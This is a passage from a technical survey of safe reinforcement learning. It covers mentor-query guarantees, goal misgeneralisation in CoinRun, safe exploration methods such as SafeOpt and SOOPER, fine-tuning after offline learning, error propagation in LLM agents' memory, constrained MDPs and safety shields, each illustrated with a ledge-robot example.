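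Like other smoothness assumptions, this one can fail when a small change in the situation brings a large change in risk. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues discuss spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a distance that compares only size. They reply that a better description of the state would not treat the two spots as similar, and that the system needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the whole description. But someone still has to supply a distance that reflects the jump.

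### When a few questions are not enough

Local generalisation alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further limits on the mentor's policy, a system must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the states, numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The system never asks about at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding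 one.

The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. The class of rules of the form "stop if the ledge is closer than x metres" has a VC dimension of 1. If the class is simple by this measure, the proof also requires that states are not too concentrated in a few places. The proof doesn't need that requirement if the class is simple by a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*.

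### An algorithm that asks in unfamiliar states

The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a similarity threshold:

1. A method called Hedge gives a weight to each policy that the mentor might be following and picks one at random according to the weights. That policy proposes an action.
2. At random intervals, the system asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
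3. At every other step, the system looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If it is farther away than the threshold, the system asks, follows the answer and stores it.
4. If the stored state is close enough, the system takes the proposed action.

The third step is almost the same as the ledge rule, with asking for help as the fallback. But instead of comparing Q-values, the system tries to predict the mentor's choice.

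Hedge limits the number of errors, and the threshold limits the damage from each one to L times the threshold distance. The designer sets a smaller threshold when the planned number of steps, T, is larger. As T grows, the increase in the *total* probability of catastrophe over the mentor's then shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of readings in the state. The share of steps on which the system asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives these two factors for a million steps. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds scale, not actual probabilities.

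| Readings in the state | Factor for added risk of catastrophe | Factor for share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

With one reading, the system soon needs little help, but with 12, as in the helicopter task, it would still ask for help most of the time after a million steps. Reducing the risk factor to 0.01 would take 10⁵⁰ steps. The theory shows that a system can in principle learn safely with less and less help, but the bounds give little assurance for a system with many readings.

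The guarantee also depends on the mentor. The algorithm keeps the system almost as safe as the mentor, so the guarantee means little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it. The mentor must also answer every question immediately and always follow the same policy.

### Learning where actions cannot be undone

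The 2024 paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe. A system could avoid catastrophe and still be useless at its task. The 2025 paper adds reward, in environments where some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the system to its starting point. Plaut and colleagues prove that the system's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

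The proof starts with a method that learns from an answer at every step and converts it into one that asks only occasionally. It then adds the similarity threshold, which makes the method safe when errors can't be repaired. Finally, it shows that the same algorithm also earns a high reward.

That last stage works because the algorithm never observes payoffs, so its behaviour does not depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the researchers can choose payoffs that describe how likely each action is to lead to particular states. The guarantee for those payoffs implies that the system stays close to the states the mentor would have reached, and so its reward stays close to the mentor's.

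Earlier results of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so a system with enough time could ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many states. With one reading and a million steps, both factors are about 0.03, so the system asks less often than under the 2024 bounds but has a weaker guarantee against catastrophe.

The theorem guarantees only that the system will match the mentor. The paper also cites a result by Kosoy (2019) showing that a system can eventually approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and a limited list of possible environments.

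### Recognising an unfamiliar state

All this theory assumes that the system can measure exactly how unfamiliar a state is, which Plaut calls unrealistic. Experiments with the video game CoinRun suggest how hard this measurement can be. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to reach it. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent often jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall. It has learnt to reach the wall, which is an example of *goal misgeneralisation* because the learnt goal matched the intended one only in training.

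In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask an expert program what to do next. They first tried five triggers for asking, each a sign of uncertainty in the agent's choice of action, such as a low probability for its preferred action. All five improved the score, but the agent asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

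They then used Deep SVDD, a method that learns what normal observations look like and flags unusual ones. It did better than the signs of uncertainty, especially when it worked from the agent's internal representation of the image. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as Deep SVDD and clearly better than the signs of uncertainty. Asking at random probably helped because many of the requests came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

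To find out why the detectors did so badly, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than the other methods, but they used different clues. The program given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had learnt to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers conclude that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin at all, so no similarity measure built on it could have detected that the coin had moved.

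This result matters for any restriction that compares situations through a learnt representation. In training, the coin's position never affected what the agent should do, so the network could ignore it. Bisimulation has the same weakness by design, because it discards whatever has not affected the reward.

Plaut reports similar findings from a later study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of the situation. More elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD and a method based on several networks, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level.

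The heuristic works because a long level is a sign that the agent has missed the coin, and the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked the expert for help. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, there is a 39% chance that it has asked by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. Plaut warns that this only works because going to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall were deadly, the agent would often ask too late. He also suggests that the detectors failed because a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than the ones they usually have to detect. They might do better with larger changes, but small changes can also be dangerous.

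### Fallbacks that nobody has tested where they are needed

A baseline policy may have run safely for a long time, but only in states that it reached itself. If it also produced the record, then it has probably never encountered an unknown state. The system therefore falls back on the baseline policy in the states where there is the least evidence that the policy is safe.

Suppose the ledge robot's baseline policy always drives at 0.5 m/s and starts to brake 0.5 m from the edge. At that speed the robot stops within 0.1 m. If the learner has accelerated to 1.5 m/s before handing over control, the robot needs up to 0.9 m to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The baseline policy, which has never caused an accident, still starts to brake 0.5 m from the edge, and the robot goes over.

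García and Fernández concede that a baseline policy cannot show the correct action in every state. They ask only that its action be safer than a random one, which may not be safe enough at 1.5 m/s. Stored rescues have a similar weakness. Each has worked at least once, but perhaps in a rather different state.

Mentors can fail in the same way. The theory compares the system with the mentor, so it does not count a catastrophe that the mentor would also have caused. In the 2024 CoinRun experiments, the expert had trained on levels with the coin in random places, so it could handle the change. A human driver who takes over a car in an emergency may never have faced that situation and may have only seconds to understand it. Plaut recognises that people take time to respond and suggests that the system do nothing or follow a fallback policy until help arrives, though that policy would also need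 testing.

Designers can look for such failures in a simulator by letting the learner run, interrupting it at random moments and handing control to the fallback. This tests the fallback in states the learner reaches, but only those the simulator can reproduce. Designers can also hand over control earlier. In policy reuse, a low k often puts the baseline policy in charge while the system is still close to recorded states, where that policy is more likely to have been tested.

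## Letting the permitted actions grow

Each time a fallback takes over, the robot stands still, a person has to answer a question, or a mediocre policy performs the task. To use its fallback less often, a system needs a larger set of permitted actions, but any action added to that set may turn out to be harmful.

### Two kinds of error

A restriction can refuse a useful action or permit a harmful one. If the record of past actions stays fixed, loosening the similarity threshold reduces refusals but can permit more harmful actions, and tightening it does the reverse.

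With ε = 1, the ledge robot's original record of (10, 4), (6, 3) and (3, 1) permits no move at 8 m. Raising ε to 3.5 permits harmless moves there. But it also permits the 3 m move recorded at 6 m when the robot is 2.8 m from the edge, because the two distances differ by only 3.2 m, and that move takes the robot over the ledge.

| Threshold ε | Positions between 2 m and 10 m with no permitted move | Positions where a permitted move goes over the edge |
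|---|---|---|
| 1 m | between 4 m and 5 m, and between 7 m and 9 m | none |
| 2 m | none | none |
| 3.5 m | none | from 2.5 m to just under 3 m |

A threshold of 2 m avoids both problems here, but only because of how the operator happened to drive. If the operator had covered the same distance in two moves, of 5 m and 3 m, the record would hold (10, 5) and (5, 3), and no single threshold would avoid both problems. The threshold would have to be at least 2.5 m to permit any move at 7.5 m, but any threshold above 2 m would permit the 3 m move at some positions less than 3 m from the edge.

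The right balance also depends on how much harm each error does. If a refusal takes one minute of an operator's time and a fall is as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, permitting a doubtful move is worthwhile only if the chance of a fall is below 1 in 10,000. A few dozen recorded moves are too few to establish a probability that low.

New evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. PI-SRL gathers it by randomly changing stored actions, which can cause collisions. Other methods first calculate which untried actions are safe enough to test.

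### Adding actions with a confidence bound

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several safety limits at once. An action here is usually a choice of settings for a robot's controller. The program tries the settings on the real robot, then measures how well the robot performed and how close it came to each limit.

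SafeOpt represents each safety measurement with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a) for every action, tried or untried. The uncertainty is small near tried actions and grows with distance from them. The lower confidence bound is

l(a) = μ(a) − β σ(a)

where a larger β means more caution. An untried action a′ joins the permitted set if some action a already in the set satisfies

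l(a) − L × d(a, a′) ≥ h

Here h is the safety limit and L is the fastest rate at which the measurement can change, as in the smoothness assumption. If there are several limits, a′ must pass this test for each of them.

Suppose the ledge robot is 6 m from the edge and must always stop at least 1 m from it, so h = 1. The safety measurement is the distance left after the move. The designers set L at 1.5 to allow for slipping, and each trial has a margin of error of 0.3 m. The recorded 3 m move left 3 m, so its lower bound is 2.7 m. The rule then permits moves up to (2.7 − 1) / 1.5 = 1.13 m longer. The robot can try 4.1 m, which finishes the task in one move instead of two.

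That trial leaves 1.9 m, with a lower bound of 1.6 m, and extends the permitted moves by another 0.4 m, to 4.5 m. A trial at 4.5 m adds only 0.13 m. If the margin of error stays the same, the permitted moves approach 4.7 m but never exceed it, although the true limit is 5 m.

The quantity (l(a) − h) / L acts as a similarity threshold that shrinks as the tried action gets closer to the safety limit. The ledge rule's ε is fixed, so it can be too tight at 8 m and too loose at 2.8 m.

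SafeOpt chooses its next trial from the permitted actions that might be the best one, or that might allow more actions to be permitted if the result is good. Among these, it picks the action with the widest confidence interval.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial respects all the limits, and that after enough trials the program finds nearly the best action it can reach safely. If a band of unsafe settings separates the starting point from a much better setting, the program never crosses it. The proof requires:

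- at least one action known to be safe at the start
- measurement noise that rarely takes extreme values
- a known value of L
- a known limit B on the *norm* of the safety function, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

The program needs B to calculate β. In experiments, the method safely tuned the controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

### The bound that designers have to guess

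Designers rarely know B in practice. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb, often a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4, instead of the calculated β. The calculated value is often so cautious that it stops exploration, but a fixed value removes the guarantee.

To test whether this matters, they ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on an artificial function 10,000 times. In 2,862 of those runs, it tried at least one unsafe action, even though it had a valid value of L and started each run from a safe action.

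Fiedler and colleagues also show that a newer formula gives values of β small enough to use without losing the guarantee. But the formula still requires B, and a poor choice of B leads to the same two kinds of error. *PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a value makes the program overcautious, while too low a value may lead to unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on a known B.

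Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm whose safety depends on L instead of B. They argue that L has a clear physical meaning, since it limits how fast a quantity can change. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead computes a deliberate overestimate of B from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the result. The paper objects that L is about as hard to estimate as B.

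Fiedler and colleagues accept that designers can't use trials to find L when safety is essential, because the trials themselves would have to be safe. L must come from knowledge of the machine and its surroundings. In the ledge example, a wet floor that doubles every move raises the true L to 2, so designers who had assumed 1.5 would no longer have a guarantee.

### From settings to whole policies

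SafeOpt suits controllers with only a few settings. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, apply the same idea to policies with many parameters. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and takes account of every version of that model that fits the data. P(π) is the highest expected safety cost of a policy π under any of these versions, and D(π, π′) limits how far the costs of two policies can differ. A new policy π joins the permitted set if some permitted policy π′ satisfies

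P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where d is a safety budget, such as an acceptable average number of collisions per run. Suppose the budget is 10 and a permitted policy costs at most 6. Policies that differ from it by up to 4 are then permitted. If more data lower the worst case from 6 to 3, the allowed difference rises to 7.

ActSafe therefore first tries the permitted policies whose effects are most uncertain, and pursues reward only later. Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy it tries stays within the budget. The proof needs a safe starting policy and, as with SafeOpt, a known limit on the norm. The budget applies to the expected cost, so a single unlucky run can still exceed it.

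In two simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while exploring. A version that ignored uncertainty in the model did incur them, but it ended with a higher reward.

For tasks with camera images, neural networks replace the Gaussian processes, and the system first collects data for 200,000 steps without any safety requirement. It then broke the limits much less than the comparison methods. As and colleagues consider this warm-up realistic because designers can often collect some data under supervision. A designer with no simulator or protected test area would have to run these steps without protection.

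### Exploring from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a baseline policy that is safe but not very good, as PI-SRL does. Their algorithm, SOOPER, hands control to that policy according to predicted cost instead of distance from the record. The learner may take action a at step t only if

c + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where c is the discounted safety cost so far in the episode and d is the budget. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a and then following the baseline policy. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in the learned model, so unfamiliar actions look expensive.

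Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and there is no discounting. If an action has a predicted cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 4, the total is 11, so the baseline policy acts instead. If later trials reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 8, so the learner may take the action.

This rule addresses the problem of a baseline policy taking over too late, as when the ledge robot was already driving too fast to stop. Q includes what would happen after the handover, so a correct model would keep the learner from reaching that speed. The protection depends on how accurate the model's predictions are for states the baseline policy has rarely visited, and the uncertainty penalty has to make up for errors there.

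The learner practises inside the learned model. A practice run ends whenever the rule would hand control to the baseline policy, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. So it learns to avoid handovers where it can do better than the baseline policy.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a known norm limit, and a baseline policy that is safe under every initially plausible model. For larger tasks, the method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between several neural networks, so the guarantee holds only if that disagreement reflects the true error.

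In five tasks, the researchers trained the baseline policy under different dynamics from those it later faced. SOOPER met the safety constraint throughout training in all five, and roughly matched or outperformed every other method that met it. In another test, they trained the baseline policy on 2 million recorded steps, and SOOPER again improved on it without breaking the constraint.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the baseline policy's reward and stayed within the safety constraint throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the car was reset between episodes, and they list learning without resets as an open problem.

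### New trials after offline learning

Many systems first learn from a fixed record and then improve through new trials, a step called *fine-tuning*. The designer must decide whether to keep the restriction from the first stage during fine-tuning. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), for example, trains robots with TD3+BC but drops its penalty during fine-tuning, because keeping it may hinder adaptation.

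*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares several options in 63 combinations of task, record and offline method. It expresses the best score reached in fine-tuning as the starting score, minus the largest drop below it, plus the climb from the lowest point. For a system that starts at 60, falls to 40 and peaks at 85, this is 60 − 20 + 45 = 85. On a real machine, the drop of 20 may matter more than the peak.

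In 32 combinations, the offline policy was clearly better than the average run in its record. Keeping the restriction in these cases made the early drop in performance smaller but severely limited later improvement. In 27 of the 32, it worked better to drop the restriction and let the offline policy collect 5,000 steps of new data before changing the policy. Keeping the restriction did better only when the policy was already close to optimal.

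In another 23 combinations, the offline policy was clearly worse than its record. Methods that kept training on the old record did best in 19 of these. Resetting the neural networks to random values even helped in 13 of the 23, although this destroyed the initial performance.

Performance can still fall when an offline method is used for fine-tuning. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) tested IQL, an offline method that avoids estimating the values of untried actions, and found that fine-tuning with it lowered performance in almost every case. In a longer run with the Hopper robot, the score dropped sharply but recovered, and was above its starting level after a million steps.

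Average success can also rise while success on some tasks falls. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) fine-tuned several kinds of policy on ten tasks. A *Gaussian policy*, which draws its actions from a bell curve around a single preferred action, raised its average success rate only from 61.5% to 62.9%. Its success rate rose from 34.7% to 94.7% in a large maze but fell from 97.3% to 33.3% on a puzzle. A *flow policy*, which can represent several distinct good actions in the same state, raised its average from 57.1% to 73.1%.

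*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning in the case where the original record is no longer available, for instance because of privacy rules. In these systems, a network has learnt from the record which actions are plausible, and Q-values guide the choice among them. If the network keeps learning during fine-tuning, it copies the system's own recent behaviour, so the range of actions narrows, the new data become repetitive, and the Q-values get worse.

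Islam and colleagues instead froze the network and updated only the parts that choose among its actions. The success rate was 85% instead of 40% on a task with two cubes, and 71% instead of 19% on a football task for a four-legged robot. Freezing did not help when the network could represent only a single preferred action. In one method, a separate policy learns to stay close to the frozen network's actions, and removing that requirement reduced the success rate to zero.

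These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that keeping the restriction slowed improvement. But the restriction in their test penalised actions outside the new data, so it also tied the system to its own recent behaviour. A fixed and varied set of actions from the original record may leave more room to improve. Both studies measured reward or success and did not count accidents, so a learning curve that looks safe could still include harmful trials.

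### When the environment changes

Islam and colleagues note that a frozen set of permitted actions may need to adapt if the environment changes a lot. A fixed record has the same weakness because its entries describe what worked at the time.

Suppose the ledge robot, starting from 6 m, has made its 3 m move 50 times and has always stopped before a warning line. Its brakes then wear out, and the next five moves cross the line. The basic record stores no outcomes, so the move remains permitted. If the system adds its own actions to the record, each bad move becomes another precedent. Under a count threshold, the action now looks better supported, with 55 uses instead of 50.

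Recording outcomes helps, but old successes can outweigh new failures. Suppose a move succeeded 50 times, then stopped working and has failed all five times since. Its overall success rate is still 91%, but the rate is 50% over the last ten uses and 0% over the last five. Counting fewer past uses reveals the change sooner, but it makes estimates noisier and discards experience of rare situations.

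Deleting old entries returns control to the fallback, as in PI-SRL, but this helps only if the fallback still works after the change. A baseline policy designed for good brakes, for example, may fail for the same reason as the recorded action.

Berkenkamp and colleagues analyse a version of SafeOpt that never removes an action from the permitted set, because their proof requires that the set never shrinks. If a motor weakens after the program approves a setting, the setting stays approved. Their practical version relaxes this requirement.

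They also let designers include outside conditions, such as the weather or the battery level, as *context*. The program multiplies the similarity of two settings by the similarity of their contexts. If the settings have a similarity of 0.9 but the contexts only 0.2, the combined similarity is 0.18, so a trial on a full battery provides little evidence about a nearly empty one. This works only for conditions the designers foresaw and can measure.

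### Errors repeated from an agent's memory

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often store past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples. This is looser than the ledge rule, because the agent may depart from its examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents often stay close to their examples anyway. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

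A wrong entry therefore has more influence when it closely matches the current task. If the agent copies the error and stores the result, it can retrieve either the original or the copy in later tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested this with three agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

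| Rule for the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed set of examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add every completed task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Add tasks that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Same, and delete entries the model rates as unhelpful | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Add tasks that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
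| Same, and delete entries that led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, though only slightly for network attacks. Deleting entries helped when the program judged them by the correct answers. When a language model judged them instead, deleting entries lowered the scores for driving and network attacks, partly because the model sometimes removed useful examples. The best results depended on having the correct answers, which a working system usually lacks unless a person checks its output.

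To confirm that errors spread through the memory, the researchers replaced the driving agent's retrieved outputs with correct ones, and performance improved at once. When the agent stored everything, it fell further behind this error-free version over time. In another test, they added errors to the initial examples, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks even though the memory was fixed.

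Xiong and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three groups and presented one group after another, to simulate a change in the agent's work. With selective addition and deletion, the agent performed about as well as it did without the change. However, the correct answer to each task stayed the same, so the test did not cover cases where a formerly correct action becomes wrong, as with the worn brakes.

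Many agents also store general rules drawn from their experience. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. The rule leads the agent to take wrong actions, which it stores. Deleting the rule leaves those actions in memory, and the agent can draw the same rule from them again.

Wang and colleagues' alternative keeps the records of past tasks but writes new guidance for each task and then discards it. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded on 54.7% of tasks when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it kept the guidance. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%. They found that faulty old rules and faulty new ones tended to occur together, but did not prove that one caused the other. Their method still keeps the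 records, so an old mistake can return through them.

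## How the restriction compares with constrained and conservative methods

The restriction permits only actions recorded in similar situations and does not measure harm. Most methods in safe reinforcement learning measure harm directly, for example by counting collisions, and try to limit it. Conservative methods also rely on past behaviour, but they usually discourage departures from it instead of forbidding them.

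### Limits on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost to the usual reward. The designer decides what counts as a cost, for example 1 for each fall, and sets a limit d. The learner then looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π) for which the expected total cost satisfies

J_C(π) ≤ d

This requires no record, similarity measure or baseline policy, but the system must be able to observe the cost.

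The usual solution turns the limit into a penalty. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting problem as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of [ J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d) ]

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall while it respects it.

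Suppose the ledge robot at 6 m can finish with two safe moves, for a total reward of −2, or with one 5 m move, for −1. The wheels slip on 2% of the long moves, and the robot falls. Each fall counts as 1 toward a limit of 0.01 per run. The robot chooses the long move until λ exceeds 50. If λ starts at 0 and each update raises it by ten times the amount by which the fall rate exceeds the limit, reaching 50 takes 500 updates. With one run per update, the robot would fall about ten times during those updates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting, and that designers should not mistake such methods for a hard safety filter.

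The robot also keeps falling after training, because the best policy within the limit makes the long move half the time. It falls once in 100 runs and still satisfies the constraint. Under the limit, 100 small bumps also count the same as one accident with a cost of 100. Setting the limit d to 0 rules out only the risks that have already caused accidents in training. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds that a very low limit can lead an agent to avoid mistakes by not moving.

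*Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO) tries to respect the limit at every update. As *CSPO* (2026) sets out the method, CPO uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of a new one, and requires

J_C(current policy) + (average extra cost per step) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

If the limit is 10, the current cost is 6 and γ is 0.99, the new policy's actions may incur at most 0.04 more cost per step on average. CPO also keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the prediction is reliable only for similar policies. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), each new policy keeps its average cost within the limit, up to a bounded error, but CPO requires more computation.

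On a wet floor, a robot trained with either method would keep using the moves it learnt on a dry one. To keep it safe, designers would have to add the floor's condition to the state and train the robot on wet floors, preferably in a simulator, because it would fall while learning which moves are unsafe.

### Correcting each action with a model of danger

A *shield* is a filter that replaces an action if a model predicts danger. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a shield for physical systems such as cooling units and robots. Their *safety layer* monitors a reading c that must stay below a limit C. Before the learner starts, a neural network g learns from logged data how strongly an action a changes the reading in each state s:

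c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) × a

If the proposed action would break the limit, the layer makes the smallest change that prevents this. With a single action variable, it subtracts

(c(s) + g(s) × a − C) / g(s)

For the ledge robot, c can be minus the distance to the edge, so that higher readings are more dangerous. On a dry floor g is 1, and C = −1 keeps the robot at least 1 m from the edge. If the learner proposes a 5 m move when the robot is 5.5 m from the edge, the predicted reading is −0.5, which is 0.5 too high. The layer shortens the move to 4.5 m, and the robot finishes the task in one step. The ledge rule would have allowed only the recorded 3 m move, so the robot would have needed a second move.

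The layer's corrections are only as accurate as its model. On the wet floor that doubles every move, the true value of g is 2, so the corrected 4.5 m move becomes 9 m and the robot falls. If the network had a wetness reading and had trained on wet floors, it would cut the proposed 5 m to 2.25 m, and the robot would slide to a stop 1 m from the edge.

Dalal and his co-authors trained each model once, on 1,000 episodes of random actions. Further training during learning brought no benefit in their simulations, but it might help if, for example, a floor becomes wet later. They tested the layer on four tasks that involved keeping a ball inside a region or steering a spaceship between walls. The layer prevented every violation in ten runs of each task. A learner that was instead penalized for approaching the walls broke the limits in many episodes, at every margin they tried.

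The method assumes that actions have fairly short-term effects and that only one limit matters at a time. It also needed varied data. When a single random action was repeated throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the layer worked less well. A careful operator's record suits the restriction, but it may therefore be poor data for training a model to predict danger.

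*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies the general form of this correction, which replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. An action counts as safe only if the system still has a way to stay safe indefinitely after taking it. Designers have to calculate the set of safe actions from a model beforehand. If the set is correct, the method guarantees safety at every step of training and use.

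Projection can make learning harder. From 5.5 m, proposals of 5 m, 7 m and 20 m all become 4.5 m and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal about which proposal was closest to being safe. Markgraf and her co-authors call this *action aliasing*. A filter that replaced each proposal with the nearest recorded action would have the same problem.

One study compared two ways of training with projection, treating the correction as part of the environment or building it into the policy network, on four simulated tasks that included a pendulum and a quadrotor. When the policy contained no randomness, treating the correction as part of the environment clearly worked better on the three harder tasks, because several runs with the correction built into the network failed to learn. Penalising large corrections fixed these failures. One of the improved versions of the built-in method then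 always matched or beat the other method, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

### Shields that learn what is dangerous

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) considers environments where designers may not know the probabilities of moving between states. Its system trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid unsafe states. It allows the task policy's action only if the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a threshold, assuming the backup policy takes over at the next step. The thresholds for all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk budget. With ε = 5% and 100 steps, equal thresholds would be 0.05% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli describe as typically too conservative. In practice, they subtract only each step's immediate risk from the remaining budget.

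If designers know the transition probabilities, the guarantee holds from the start of training. If the system has to estimate them, the theorem requires it to try every action in every state roughly

(H / ε′)² × |S| × ln(|A| |S| / δ)

times. H is the number of steps within which a danger must show itself, ε′ the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure. With 25 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 190 million trials of each action in each state, before a constant factor. The trials include the dangerous actions, so this guarantee cannot protect a real robot while it gathers the data.

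In experiments on small simulated environments, the system reached the required safety probability in almost all cases, falling short mainly in the larger environments. The competing methods, which included CPO and two Lagrangian methods, varied more in safety and often earned less reward even when they met the requirement.

RECREG can also enforce rules about sequences of events. In the Atari game Seaquest, one rule required the player's submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A restriction based on similar states could not express this rule unless the state included the number of steps since the pickup.

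A wet floor would require the same additions as for the safety layer, plus a backup policy that can stop the robot on it.

### Blocking only past mistakes

Shperberg and his co-authors start without a model and learn from accidents. Their algorithm, ShieldPPO, stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table T. The permitted actions are

A(s) = { a : (s, a) is not in T }

With an empty record, the ledge rule permits no actions and ShieldPPO permits all of them. New entries expand what the ledge rule permits and reduce what ShieldPPO permits.

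ShieldPPO never repeats a recorded mistake, but it can make each mistake once. Suppose the ledge robot's measured distances and its moves are all multiples of 10 cm, up to 10 m. Between 2.1 m and 10 m from the edge, 3,240 combinations of distance and move take it to the edge or beyond, and blocking one of them does not block the others.

ShieldPPO was tested in LavaGrid, a grid where some squares occasionally turn into lava. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. ShieldPPO was the only method that converged to the best policy. CPO learnt a fairly good one, and most of the others ended up hardly moving. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO, but only because they almost never moved. When ten agents shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

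LavaGrid suits an algorithm that stores exact mistakes in a table. The agents received a code for each arrangement of lava but could not see the lava itself, so no method could generalise from one arrangement to another. The algorithm also needs discrete states and reliable information about which action caused an accident. If a robot accelerates until it can no longer stop, the algorithm needs to block the acceleration rather than the last move before the fall.

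If the robot fell once from 5.5 m on a wet floor, the table would block the 3 m move there even on a dry floor, where that move is harmless. Adding wetness to the state would separate the two cases, but the robot would still have to fall once for every fatal move on a wet floor.

### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) learns from a fixed record and reduces the Q-values of actions outside it. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe its aim as estimates that do not exceed the true values. To the usual training error, CQL adds

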